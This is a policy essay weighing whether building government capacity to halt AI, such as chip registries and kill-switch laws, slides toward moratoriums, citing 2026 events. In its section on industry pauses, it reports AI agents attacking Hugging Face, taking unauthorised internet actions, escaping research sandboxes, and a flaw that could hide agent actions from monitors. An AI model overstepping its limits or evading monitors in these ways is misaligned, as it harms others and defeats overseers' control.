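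The history of civil unions suggests that a first step can succeed even when many of its supporters are open about wanting a second. When Vermont created civil unions in 2000, opponents said that marriage would follow, and many gay rights activists openly hoped so. Evan Wolfson, a lawyer who campaigned for marriage throughout, named the organisation he founded in 2003 Freedom to Marry. Vermont moved from civil unions to marriage in 2009, Connecticut and New Hampshire did the same at about that time, and the Supreme Court extended same-sex marriage to the whole country in 2015.

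Openness did cause setbacks along the way. In November 2004, the year same-sex marriages began in Massachusetts, voters in eleven states approved constitutional bans on them. Most of the bans were worded broadly enough to threaten civil unions too, so people who feared same-sex marriage also voted against the more limited step of civil unions.

Some politicians were more guarded than Wolfson. Barack Obama supported civil unions and opposed same-sex marriage in his 2008 campaign, and his adviser David Axelrod wrote in 2015 that Obama had held back his real view for political reasons. Obama disputed that account. By then a clear majority of Americans supported same-sex marriage, and the disclosure did him little visible harm. People apparently find it easy to forgive a concealed aim that has become popular. Shields, by contrast, was open about an aim that stayed unpopular, and his opponents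 kept quoting him.

Advocates of a halt don't know which of these positions they will be in ten years from now. Those who have already published their aim can't take it back, and legislators will hear about it from someone, so the advocates' best course is to raise it themselves when they ask for an off switch and explain why they want the switch first. A joint letter is different, because a text that called for a halt would misrepresent signers who don't want one. Its drafters can leave the ultimate aim open, provided that the signers who do want a halt say so when a legislator asks.

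## Is the slippery-slope argument sound?

An advocate who says openly that a registry should lead to a halt gives opponents of a halt a reason to oppose the registry. That reason is good only if the registry would make halts more likely and the resulting halts would do harm. People who make the slippery-slope argument often assume both, and critics often call it a fallacy without further argument.

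Legal scholars take the slippery-slope argument more seriously. Frederick Schauer wrote the leading article on the subject in 1985. The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, quotes his warning that many such claims are exaggerated and that anyone who makes one must supply "the necessary empirical support". But Schauer also explained that a clear line between two policies doesn't settle the matter, because the people who draw the line may not be the people who later apply it.

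Schauer wrote mainly about courts. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, extended the analysis to legislatures and voters. He counts as a slippery slope any case in which decision A, which someone may like, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about B, which that person opposes. A need not logically require B, so pointing out that a chip registry doesn't entail a moratorium doesn't answer someone who claims only that the registry makes a moratorium more likely.

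Rizzo and Whitman's *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003) divides a slippery-slope argument into an acceptable first decision, an unacceptable later one, and a process by which the first makes the later one more likely. Critics of halt preparedness usually name the two decisions but not the process.

Rizzo and Whitman also set out three objections that any slippery-slope argument has to meet. One is that it treats future decision-makers as if they had no choice, when they could accept the registry and refuse the halt. Volokh answers that a majority may still be able to refuse later but no longer want to. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* gives the example of Princeton, where a health commission official said in 1993 that there was no slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places, and the commission later banned smoking in restaurants and taverns.

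Another objection is that if the first step leads to disaster, it should already look bad. It does look bad to anyone who foresees the disaster, and critics make the argument to try to get legislators to foresee it. The third objection is that the later decision will look right to the people who make it, and they may know more by then. This is harder to answer for AI. If voters in 2030 support a halt because an AI system has done something terrible, they will be acting on something they have learned. The slippery-slope argument is therefore strongest against halts that the evidence doesn't justify.

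The philosopher Hugh LaFollette is more sceptical of slippery-slope arguments. In *Living on a Slippery Slope* he argues that they sway people even when the details are vague, and that a better argument of another kind can always replace a sound one. Much of Adam Thierer's case against the kill switch would still hold without the slippery slope, because he can object to officials abusing a power without predicting a moratorium. But the claim that preparation leads to a pause is itself a slippery-slope argument, so critics who make it have to show how preparation would lead to a pause.

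### Making a halt cheaper

Volokh describes several ways A can lead to B. In the simplest, A makes B cheaper. He imagines a city voting on whether to put police cameras on street lamps, where 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. In each of the last two groups, 30% think any cameras cost too much. At first, cameras with face recognition would get only 42% of the vote, but plain cameras would get 56%. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and face recognition passes with 60%, though nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

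Volokh suggests asking whether a measure gives the government information, tools, experience or legal power that would make a later measure easier. A chip registry gives it most of these. Officials would know where the computing power is, and after a few years of inspections they would know how to check a data centre. Legislators who had opposed a halt because nobody could enforce it would lose that reason.

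A kill switch like the one in the Lieu–Moran bill gives the government much less. It stops a finished model at one company, and officials would learn little more about who is training what. This mechanism is therefore a far stronger reason to worry about chip registries and licensed chips than about shutdown duties, even though the latter attracted most of the attention in 2026.

Supporters of preparedness can't deny that a registry would make a halt easier, because that is their stated purpose. MIRI wants humanity to preserve the option to halt. But in the gun debate, many supporters of registration just want to solve crimes, so easier confiscation would be a side effect. MIRI and its critics agree that a registry would make a halt easier but disagree about whether that would be good.

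### Attitudes, small steps and political power

People with little time often treat a law's existence as evidence that its premise is right. Volokh expects this to happen most when the subject is complicated, voters have no strong views on it, and they trust the lawmakers. AI meets the first two conditions for many voters. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted a total gun ban and defended an assault weapons ban as a way to "desensitize the public to the regulation of weapons". An advocate of a halt could support a registry for the same reason.

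The effect depends on why people think the law exists, as Volokh explains in a later post on The Volokh Conspiracy. If Congress justified a registry as a way to stop chip smuggling, voters would learn that smuggling is a problem, which is no reason to stop training models. If Congress justified it by the danger of losing control of AI, voters would learn something that does support a halt. The mild language that Nate Soares disliked in the July letter would therefore make this kind of slide less likely. Critics who warn of the slide would also make it less likely if they persuaded the public that the law was regulatory capture by Anthropic and OpenAI, because Volokh thinks that voters learn less from a law they regard as a deal for special interests.

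A series of changes can also get through because each is too small to notice. Voters have little reason to study a technical amendment, journalists rarely cover the sixth in a series, and people who object to a minor change look like extremists. The yearly revisions of the AI Kill Switch Act's definitions could work this way. If the Secretary of Homeland Security lowered the $100 million computing threshold by 20% each year (a hypothetical rate), it would be about $11 million after ten years, and no single revision would be likely to make the news.

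Companies' reactions could prompt such revisions. Rizzo and Whitman describe slippery slopes that start when a rule changes people's incentives. In their example, a price ceiling on milk leads suppliers to produce less, and consumers then demand controls on the price of cows. Similarly, developers might keep their training runs just below a reporting threshold, and regulators might lower the threshold in response. The FRONTIER Act guards against this by letting officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

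Small steps could expand a registry from a few companies to hundreds, but they are much less likely to produce a halt, because everyone would notice if frontier training stopped and the companies would draw attention to it. The slippery-slope argument therefore supports Rand Paul's worry about breadth better than it supports the charge of a pause by stealth.

A law can also change who has political power. In another of Volokh's examples, half the voters own guns, and voters as a whole oppose a handgun ban by 52.5% to 47.5%. Expensive training requirements then reduce gun owners to 40% of the population. The ban now has 53% support, although opinion within each group hasn't changed.

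Halt preparedness would probably not shrink the other side like this. A registry doesn't discourage people from using AI, and the number of people whose work depends on it is likely to keep growing. Preparedness would create some new interest groups, including a federal office, auditors and licensed assessors. They would have reason to press for more audits, but a halt would leave auditors with fewer models to audit. Companies that sell chips with built-in verification might gain from stricter monitoring, but they also need customers to keep buying chips.

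Perceived power can also matter. Legislators don't know how many votes a movement controls, so they guess from its recent victories. If ControlAI helped to pass a kill-switch bill, some legislators might take its call for a worldwide prohibition more seriously. Volokh therefore thinks it can be rational to oppose even modest proposals from groups that also want radical ones, "distasteful as it may be". MIRI and ControlAI have chosen to be candid about their aims, and one drawback is that opponents can easily identify them as such groups.

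Volokh's remedy is a bargain that gives both sides something, so that neither looks unstoppable. The FRONTIER Act resembles such a bargain because it combines a new emergency power with limits on the states and the President.

### A vote that slides to a halt

The last mechanism depends on voters who dislike compromises. Most people who want no regulation would presumably prefer a little regulation to a lot. Volokh calls such preferences single-peaked, because a person likes options less the further they are from a favourite in either direction. But some people prefer both extremes to the middle, and a few of them can make a compromise unstable.

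Suppose that voters can choose between doing nothing (0), building the capacity to halt AI (A), and halting it (B). The shares are invented.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | B | A | 0 |
| 25% | A | 0 | B |
| 20% | 0 | B | A |
| 20% | 0 | A | B |

The 20% in the third row would rather leave AI alone, and they like capacity least. They may fear that officials would use a standing power selectively, against companies the officials dislike. A halt that bound everyone equally would seem fairer to them.

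In a vote between capacity (A) and no capacity (0), A wins by 60 to 40. Once A is law, somebody proposes a halt (B), which beats A by 55 to 45. The 25% who wanted only capacity helped to pass it, and they now have the outcome they like least.

Yet voters prefer 0 to B by 65 to 35, so a proposal to repeal everything would pass by a wider margin than either earlier proposal. Voters would then be back where they started, and capacity could win again. In this example, a halt lasts only if something makes it hard to reverse. In Volokh's camera example, the money is already spent, so some people who never wanted cameras see no point in removing them. A halt might be hard to undo if chip factories had converted their production lines or companies had gone bankrupt.

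The American legislative process could also make the halt hard to reverse. If legislators divided like these voters, 65% would back repeal, just short of the two-thirds needed in each house to override a veto by a president who favoured the halt. The same process also makes the halt harder to pass. Most bills need 60 of the 100 Senate votes to end debate, so a bill for the capacity to halt would just get through, while a halt with 55 votes would fail.

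A halt is therefore likelier to come by a route that avoids a vote, and both House bills provide one by letting a Cabinet secretary issue the order. If capacity lets an official order a halt that only a new law can end, a president could veto that law and keep the halt going against the wishes of 65% of the legislature. Expiry dates help less if an official can extend them, and under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce can keep renewing a final order. If only Congress could renew it, the halt would need those 60 votes in the Senate and would get 55. Officials do need a separate order against each developer, which makes this slide slower and easier to challenge.

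The slide also happens only if enough people like the middle option least. If half of the third group ranked capacity second instead of last, B would lose to A by 45 to 55 and the law would stay at capacity. Nobody seems to have surveyed people's preferences among the three options, so critics can't yet show that the third group is large enough.

Fear of a slide can change the result. If the 25% of voters who want only capacity expected a halt to follow, they might vote against capacity, and doing nothing would win by 65 to 35, although 60% of voters prefer capacity to nothing. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. He thinks constitutional rights can reduce it, because people accept small burdens more readily when courts will block large ones. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that confiscating guns is unconstitutional, though The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June* notes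 that a 5–4 ruling may not be safe. AI developers have no protection as firm, so advocates who want moderate votes have to put the limits into the law.

### When is a likelier halt worth having?

The mechanisms concern how likely a halt becomes, but the critic also has to show that the extra halts would be bad overall. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a halt may or may not become warranted over the next ten years. Without the capacity, a government would halt AI with probability 0.2 if a halt were warranted and 0.02 if it were not. With the capacity, these probabilities rise to 0.6 and 0.10. A warranted halt brings 50 units of benefit, and an unwarranted one does 10 units of harm.

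Let p be the chance that a halt becomes warranted. The capacity then brings:

- an expected gain of p × (0.6 − 0.2) × 50 = 20p;
- an expected loss of (1 − p) × (0.10 − 0.02) × 10 = 0.8(1 − p).

The gain is larger when p, the chance of needing a halt, is above 0.8 ÷ 20.8, or about 3.8%. In this example the critics are right that capacity leads to unwarranted halts, making them five times as likely. Capacity is still worth having for someone who puts p at 5%, but not for someone who puts it at 1%.

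The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes only one of them.

| Change to the example | Capacity pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8% |
| Running the capacity costs 1 unit whether or not anyone uses it | 8.7% |
| Officials can't tell when a halt is warranted, so capacity raises both probabilities by 0.4 | 16.7% |
| Capacity barely works, and raises the chance of a warranted halt only from 0.2 to 0.25 | 24% |

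The last row is the worst case for advocates. Michael Vermeer of RAND called a worldwide cut-off almost impossible, and if he is right, building the capacity could bring most of the risk of misuse and little of the protection. The third row shows why good triggers matter. A bill that let officials act on a vague definition of loss of control would make unwarranted halts more likely without helping much in a real emergency.

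### Would a temporary pause become permanent?

The example counts an unwarranted halt as a loss of 10 units, which assumes that somebody eventually ends it. In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, the researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would either fail or become dangerous. If some countries refused to join, she argued, research would move there, and researchers in the pausing countries could train models remotely on foreign hardware. If every country joined, she thought, the global government needed to enforce the pause would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who co-wrote MIRI's agenda) argued in the same debate that a pause might become indefinite, and that the evidence for an AI catastrophe was too weak to justify a global police state.

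Falling hardware prices are the main reason to expect enforcement to tighten. By Belrose's figures, the computing power that a given sum buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a banned training run that costs $160 million today would cost $10 million in ten years and about $625,000 in twenty. A government that at first had to watch only a few companies would end up watching thousands of firms, universities and criminals to enforce the same ban.

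In Volokh's account, when many people break a law, even voters who never much liked it tend to want it enforced, because they dislike seeing others get away with it. Politicians would rather ask for stricter enforcement than admit a mistake. A pause that people evade could therefore lead to more surveillance instead of repeal.

A pause could also become harder to end the longer it lasted. Belrose warned that if chips kept improving during a pause, lifting it would allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities. She presented this as a danger of pausing, but the jump would grow each year, which would also give cautious officials a reason to keep the pause going. She expected the debate over when to end it to become a culture-war issue almost unconnected to the state of safety research.

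One reply in the same debate was that a government could also ban AI research and better chips, which looked much easier than building a global police state. MIRI's draft treaty restricts both. That would slow the fall in prices, but officials would have to watch researchers and chip designers as well as data centres. People who fear tyranny may not find it reassuring to swap growing surveillance of computers for immediate restrictions on research.

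Another reply is to pause only after failed safety tests, and to end the pause when the developer shows that it has dealt with the risk. This gives the pause a stated end, which a ban on everything above a fixed size lacks. But someone has to judge whether the developer has succeeded, and the judge may never be satisfied. The participant who proposed the conditional pause expected it to last longer than an unconditional one, because people would have seen clearer evidence of danger by the time it began.

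A world without a pause may also end in tyranny. Belrose herself argued that a sudden advance could concentrate immense power in one or a few AI systems. Her argument therefore requires comparing the risk of tyranny with and without a pause, and nobody has good estimates of either. Part of the objection does apply directly to preparation, because chips that need official permission to run would give a government great power even if it never halted anything.

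In the worked example, suppose that one halt in ten, warranted or not, became permanent and tyrannical, with a net loss of 50 units. An average warranted halt would be worth 40 units, an average unwarranted one would lose 14, and capacity would be worth having when p is above about 6.5%. If half of all halts ended that way, warranted ones would be worth nothing on average and capacity would never be worth having. So Belrose and Barnett's argument can succeed without showing that permanence is certain, but a small risk of it is enough only if permanence would be far worse than whatever the halt prevents.

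### The slope in the other direction

Volokh points out that refusing A can also make B more likely, for instance when voters lose patience with people who block every modest measure. Applied to AI, the argument is that an unprepared government will still act in an emergency, but more crudely. After a serious disaster, the public demands action, and politicians use whatever powers they have. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 worked in roughly this way.

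Lack of preparation could make a halt worse. Officials who couldn't disable one capability might have to shut down a whole product, and officials who didn't know which data centres were training dangerous models might cut power to all of them. Without inspectors, they couldn't verify that rivals had stopped or tell when work could safely resume, so the halt could last longer than necessary. The cheaper hardware that Belrose describes would also make a halt ten years from now more intrusive than one today, and MIRI uses the same trend to argue for building the infrastructure early.

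Suppose, again with invented figures, that an unprepared halt does 30 units of good if warranted and 30 units of harm if unwarranted, while a prepared one keeps the original values of 50 and 10. Building the capacity to halt is then worthwhile if the chance of needing a halt is above about 1.6%, down from 3.8%. Preparation still makes unwarranted halts more common, but each one does less damage.

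This is also a slippery-slope argument, and it needs the evidence that Schauer demanded of all such arguments. An unprepared government might fail to halt anything, which opponents of a halt would prefer. The difficulty of a crude halt may also be a safeguard, because an official who can disable one feature with little disruption will probably intervene more often than one who has to shut down a whole company.

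Officials who gain a new power keep their old ones. A president with the AI Kill Switch Act could still use export controls the next time, if they were quicker or needed less explanation. The argument that preparation prevents cruder halts therefore works best for a law that also bars the cruder methods. Of the two House bills, only the FRONTIER Act is meant to do this.

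## Have steps towards preparedness led towards a halt so far?

Between June and December 2026, work on frontier models or public access to them stopped at least five times. If preparation makes halts more likely, it should have contributed to some of those stops. Preparation coming before a halt doesn't show that it caused the halt, because one frightening incident may lead the same people to do both. The reasons people gave for stopping, and what they wanted before any preparation began, are better evidence.

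### The order of 12 June

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the department allowed 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Levin notes in *What Anthropic’s Export-Control Shutdown Reveals About AI Governance* that older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept working. The think tank CEPA complained that there had been no warning or transition period. The department lifted the controls just as suddenly later in June, so the shutdown lasted at most 18 days.

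Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the government didn't publish the order, so lawyers had to infer its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the department had most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. Those rules cover intangible "technology" as well as goods, and treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation a new rule normally needs. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

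Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found this authority plausible but a poor fit. A model's weights are the clearest case of "technology", but customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff. Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might also count as technology, but that would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers. Using software on somebody else's server has not traditionally counted as an export, which is why the House passed a bill in January to make it one. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog adds that the letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

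The government and Anthropic also disagreed about what had happened. David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could yield a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities, which suggests those abilities were not the only reason for the order. Rozenshtein called the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". He wanted Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process if Washington was going to control whether frontier models were available.

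No registry, kill-switch law or verification tool played any part in this. The order did come days after Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, so a critic could say that the government did what he asked. But he had also asked for outside assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions, and the order provided neither. Before sending the letter, officials had tried to talk Anthropic out of releasing the models, according to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. They then used existing law to try to hold the models back.

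This is good evidence that governments can halt access to AI without having prepared to. It also supports the critics on a narrower point, because officials stretched a power Congress created for other purposes. If they could use an export rule to force a worldwide shutdown, they could probably stretch a chip registry or an emergency power too. The R Street Institute asked whether the government now had a kill switch for American labs that it could use whenever somebody found a vulnerability.

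So far the order has not grown into a general system of permission, although Transformer announced that one had arrived. President Trump also set up a review of frontier models before release in June, but it is voluntary. In August, five Democratic senators were still complaining about unclear standards and haphazard treatment of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Both companies kept releasing models all autumn. The shutdown did lead to a proposal for preparation, since Ted Lieu made it his main argument for the AI Kill Switch Act, but in that case the halt came before the preparation.

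### What the companies stopped

OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It says that immediately after the incident it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code. That would put the pause about a week before employees published the letter Pacing the Frontier. Axios reported that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, so the company was asking for tools that would help it slow down after it had already stopped some work without them.

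On 18 August OpenAI announced a longer stop. It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold while smaller training continued. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that OpenAI moved resources towards safety. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and on 3 September the company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra.

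Besides the attack, OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous models. In 2025 it had said it would halt development at that level until it had strong safeguards. Of the five halts, this one fits the slippery-slope argument best, because a company had fixed a threshold in advance and then stopped work as a model approached it. But the attack alone might have caused the halt, and the threshold worked as OpenAI had said it would. Someone who opposes every pause can count this halt as a downside of preparing, but it gives much less support to the fear that a limited step leads to an open-ended moratorium.

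Anthropic stopped some of its own training a little later. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company temporarily halted reinforcement learning after agents in test environments took unauthorised action on the internet. According to Anthropic's own account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the halt applied only to higher-risk training environments and lasted several weeks, and the company also halted outside evaluations of cyber capabilities.

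In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause it set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired these flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. Preparation helped to end this halt, contrary to what a critic would predict.

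The public learned about the restart only on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a day earlier the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described several new weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs. Outsiders therefore had to take OpenAI's word that it was safe to resume. On 30 November, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

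#### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's latest delay is the only one of the four company pauses that did not follow an incident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a huge body of data, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the decision proactive and said the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had yet reached. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research runs continue and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

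Amodei also introduced a waiting period. After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research that would make later models more capable. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains that he wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. That is at least four times as long as Anthropic's own wait, and he proposed it before anybody could know how Anthropic's trial would turn out. Opponents could reasonably cite this as a small step that came with a proposal for a larger one.

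The delay also came after a good deal of preparation. Amodei had signed the July letter, promised in September to let in embedded evaluators, and reported in November that they had started work. He didn't say that any of this led to the delay, and the same worry about fast-improving models would explain why he supported both the preparation and the delay. Showing a causal link would take more specific evidence, such as an evaluator's report that persuaded the company to wait.

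Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that there was much of a pause, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start. Anthropic had told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, five weeks before the essay. The writer does believe that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

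Campaigners for a real pause weren't satisfied either. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction, but wanted companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiated a deal with China. A six-week delay to one company's training run falls far short of that.

### From a pacing letter to a "pause button"

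The best evidence that steps towards preparedness lead politically towards a halt is Senator Sanders's "pause button" letter, sent to the three chief executives on 10 August, 13 days after the employees published theirs. Sanders (2026) quoted the companies' old promises to stop, declared "That moment is here" and warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the executives didn't. Twenty-four days later he and Greg Casar announced their bill.

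"Pause button" is a fair name for part of what the employees wanted, since a button does nothing until somebody presses it. But Sanders quickly turned their request for the means to pause into an argument that the time had come to pause. The letter did not say that, and the employees had no control over how he used it.

Sanders would probably have demanded a pause even without the employees' letter. On 25 February, five months before that letter, he proposed a ban on new AI data centres in a Senate speech (Gairola, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Targets Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg In Senate Speech*). His August letter also relied on the Hugging Face attack, on news that researchers had used AI to create new viruses, and on the companies' old promises. When the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the bill on 3 September, it repeated those three arguments and left out the employees' letter.

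By the time he introduced the bill, Sanders was arguing against pacing. In a statement reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he compared AI development to racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator isn't enough and "you hit the brakes". The employees' letter gave him famous names to cite in August, which may have won him some attention, but he doesn't seem to have got the idea from it. A few people supported both the letter and the bill, but that could easily be because they already feared superintelligence.

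The bill hasn't led to a halt. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) had predicted in August that AI legislation, especially from a progressive, was unlikely to become law in this Congress, and told readers to expect "messaging bills". Even a bill with no chance of passing can change what later legislators consider normal, so the lack of a halt doesn't refute the slippery-slope argument. So far, the steps have been a letter, then a demand, then a bill in committee.

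### Steps in the other direction

One of the promises Sanders quoted was out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its 2023 pledge to pause scaling. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

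A pledge of this kind is a private form of halt preparedness, because it settles in advance when a company must stop. Anthropic moved away from a halt when it weakened its pledge because of competition, in the same year that its models became much more dangerous. Yet it paused some training in August and delayed pretraining in the autumn, without the old pledge to require it. In November Amodei offered a looser pledge, writing that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That pledge has no threshold that an outsider could check.

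Rand Paul's objection alone blocked Senator Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act in September. This shows that preparedness measures are hard to pass, but it is weak evidence of how many senators support them. Even if it had passed, the bill would not have let the government order a halt.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI signed while its most advanced training was stopped, and restarted it two days later. Going by OpenAI's explanation, the accord played no part in the decision to stop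 or the decision to restart.

The administration had a good chance to ask for a power to halt AI, since six companies were in the talks and one of them was in the middle of a pause, but it settled for a voluntary accord. Earlier that month the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Someone worried that preparedness leads to a halt could still see the outside auditors as a first step, since an auditor who finds problems creates pressure to act on them.

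The companies did not support every kind of preparation either. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Only weeks before, OpenAI had endorsed the employees' request for tools to slow AI down. It may have had good objections to those audits, but its lobbying made preparation less likely.

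### Five halts and very little preparation

| Halt | What stopped | How long | Reason given | Part played by preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, June | All use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At most 18 days | A way round Fable's safeguards | None; officials used export law |
| OpenAI, July–August | Some running of models; reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks for the learning; the largest run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra was near the "Critical" level | Perhaps some, through the company's own threshold |
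| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Unauthorised action by agents | None visible |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A model reached the internet | Helped to end the halt |
| Anthropic, autumn | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January or later | Security and alignment not yet good enough | Unclear |

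Incidents explain the halts better than preparation does. Three of the four company pauses followed an agent's misbehaviour, and the government acted on a report of a bypass. None of the five halts covered the whole industry, so competitors could keep training. The list may be incomplete, because it depends on what companies chose to disclose.

This is a weak test of the slippery-slope argument, though, because most of the preparation that critics worry about hasn't happened. Congress has passed neither House bill, no government requires licensed chips, and nobody has built the verification tools that the July signers asked for. A year without a federal shutdown power can't disprove a critic's prediction that such a power would lead to a moratorium.

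The few weak measures that do exist provide a little evidence. They are the voluntary review that Trump ordered in June, the September accord, and New York's registration of developers, which was due to have begun in November. By early December they had been in operation for a combined total of about nine months, which we can round up to a year. Suppose each such measure has a 20% chance of leading to a halt in any given year under the slippery-slope theory, and a 2% chance under the rival theory (both figures are invented). None of the three has led to a halt, a result with a probability of 80% under the slippery-slope theory and 98% under its rival. A reader who began by thinking the two theories equally likely should now give the slippery-slope theory a probability of about 45%, only slightly lower than before.

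The June order deserves more weight than this calculation gives it, because it shows that the chance of a government halt was already well above zero without any preparation. It will therefore be hard to blame any halt under a future kill-switch law on the law alone, since officials might have found another way to impose it.

A better test could come in 2027. The federal bills lapse on 3 January unless Congress acts, but Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions are building. If a shutdown power becomes law, the strongest evidence of a slippery slope would be an order against a company that had suffered no incident, or a Secretary widening the definitions in a year without serious incidents. Orders after a serious attack would be much weaker evidence. If models keep getting better at breaking out of their test environments,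 there will be more halts with or without the law.

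## What has kept registries and shutdown powers from becoming bans elsewhere?

One year of weak AI measures is too little evidence to settle whether preparation leads to halts, but other fields have had registries, monitoring networks and emergency stops for decades. Critics of halt preparedness tend to cite guns and the internet, while its supporters cite nuclear testing and stock exchanges. Four well-known cases can't establish how often a first step leads to a ban, but they can help identify what prevented a ban or failed to prevent one.

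### The gun registry that Congress forbade

Many American gun owners fear that a list of guns would tell the government where to collect them. Pete Shields gave them reason to in his 1976 interview, when he described registration as the step before a handgun ban. President Lyndon Johnson had asked for national registration in 1968, but Congress only required dealers to keep sales records in their own shops. Ten years later the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms proposed that dealers send it a report every three months, without the buyers' names. Hundreds of thousands of people wrote in, nearly all against the proposal, and Congress refused to pay for centralising the records.

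Congress made that refusal permanent in the *Firearms Owners' Protection Act* (1986), which opens with findings about the right to bear arms and protection from unreasonable searches. The U.S. Code now bars any new rule that would require dealers to transfer their records to a government facility, or that would set up "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions". The Bureau may still ask about a particular gun during a criminal investigation. It asks the manufacturer and then the wholesaler who bought the gun, and then asks the dealer to look up the sale.

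Forty years later there is still no federal registry of ordinary guns. The prohibition has held under presidents of both parties, but it binds only the officials who write rules, and Congress could repeal it with an ordinary law. It has probably survived more because millions of gun owners vote than because of its legal force. AI developers have money and lobbyists but no comparable bloc of voters, so a similar prohibition in an AI law might not last as long.

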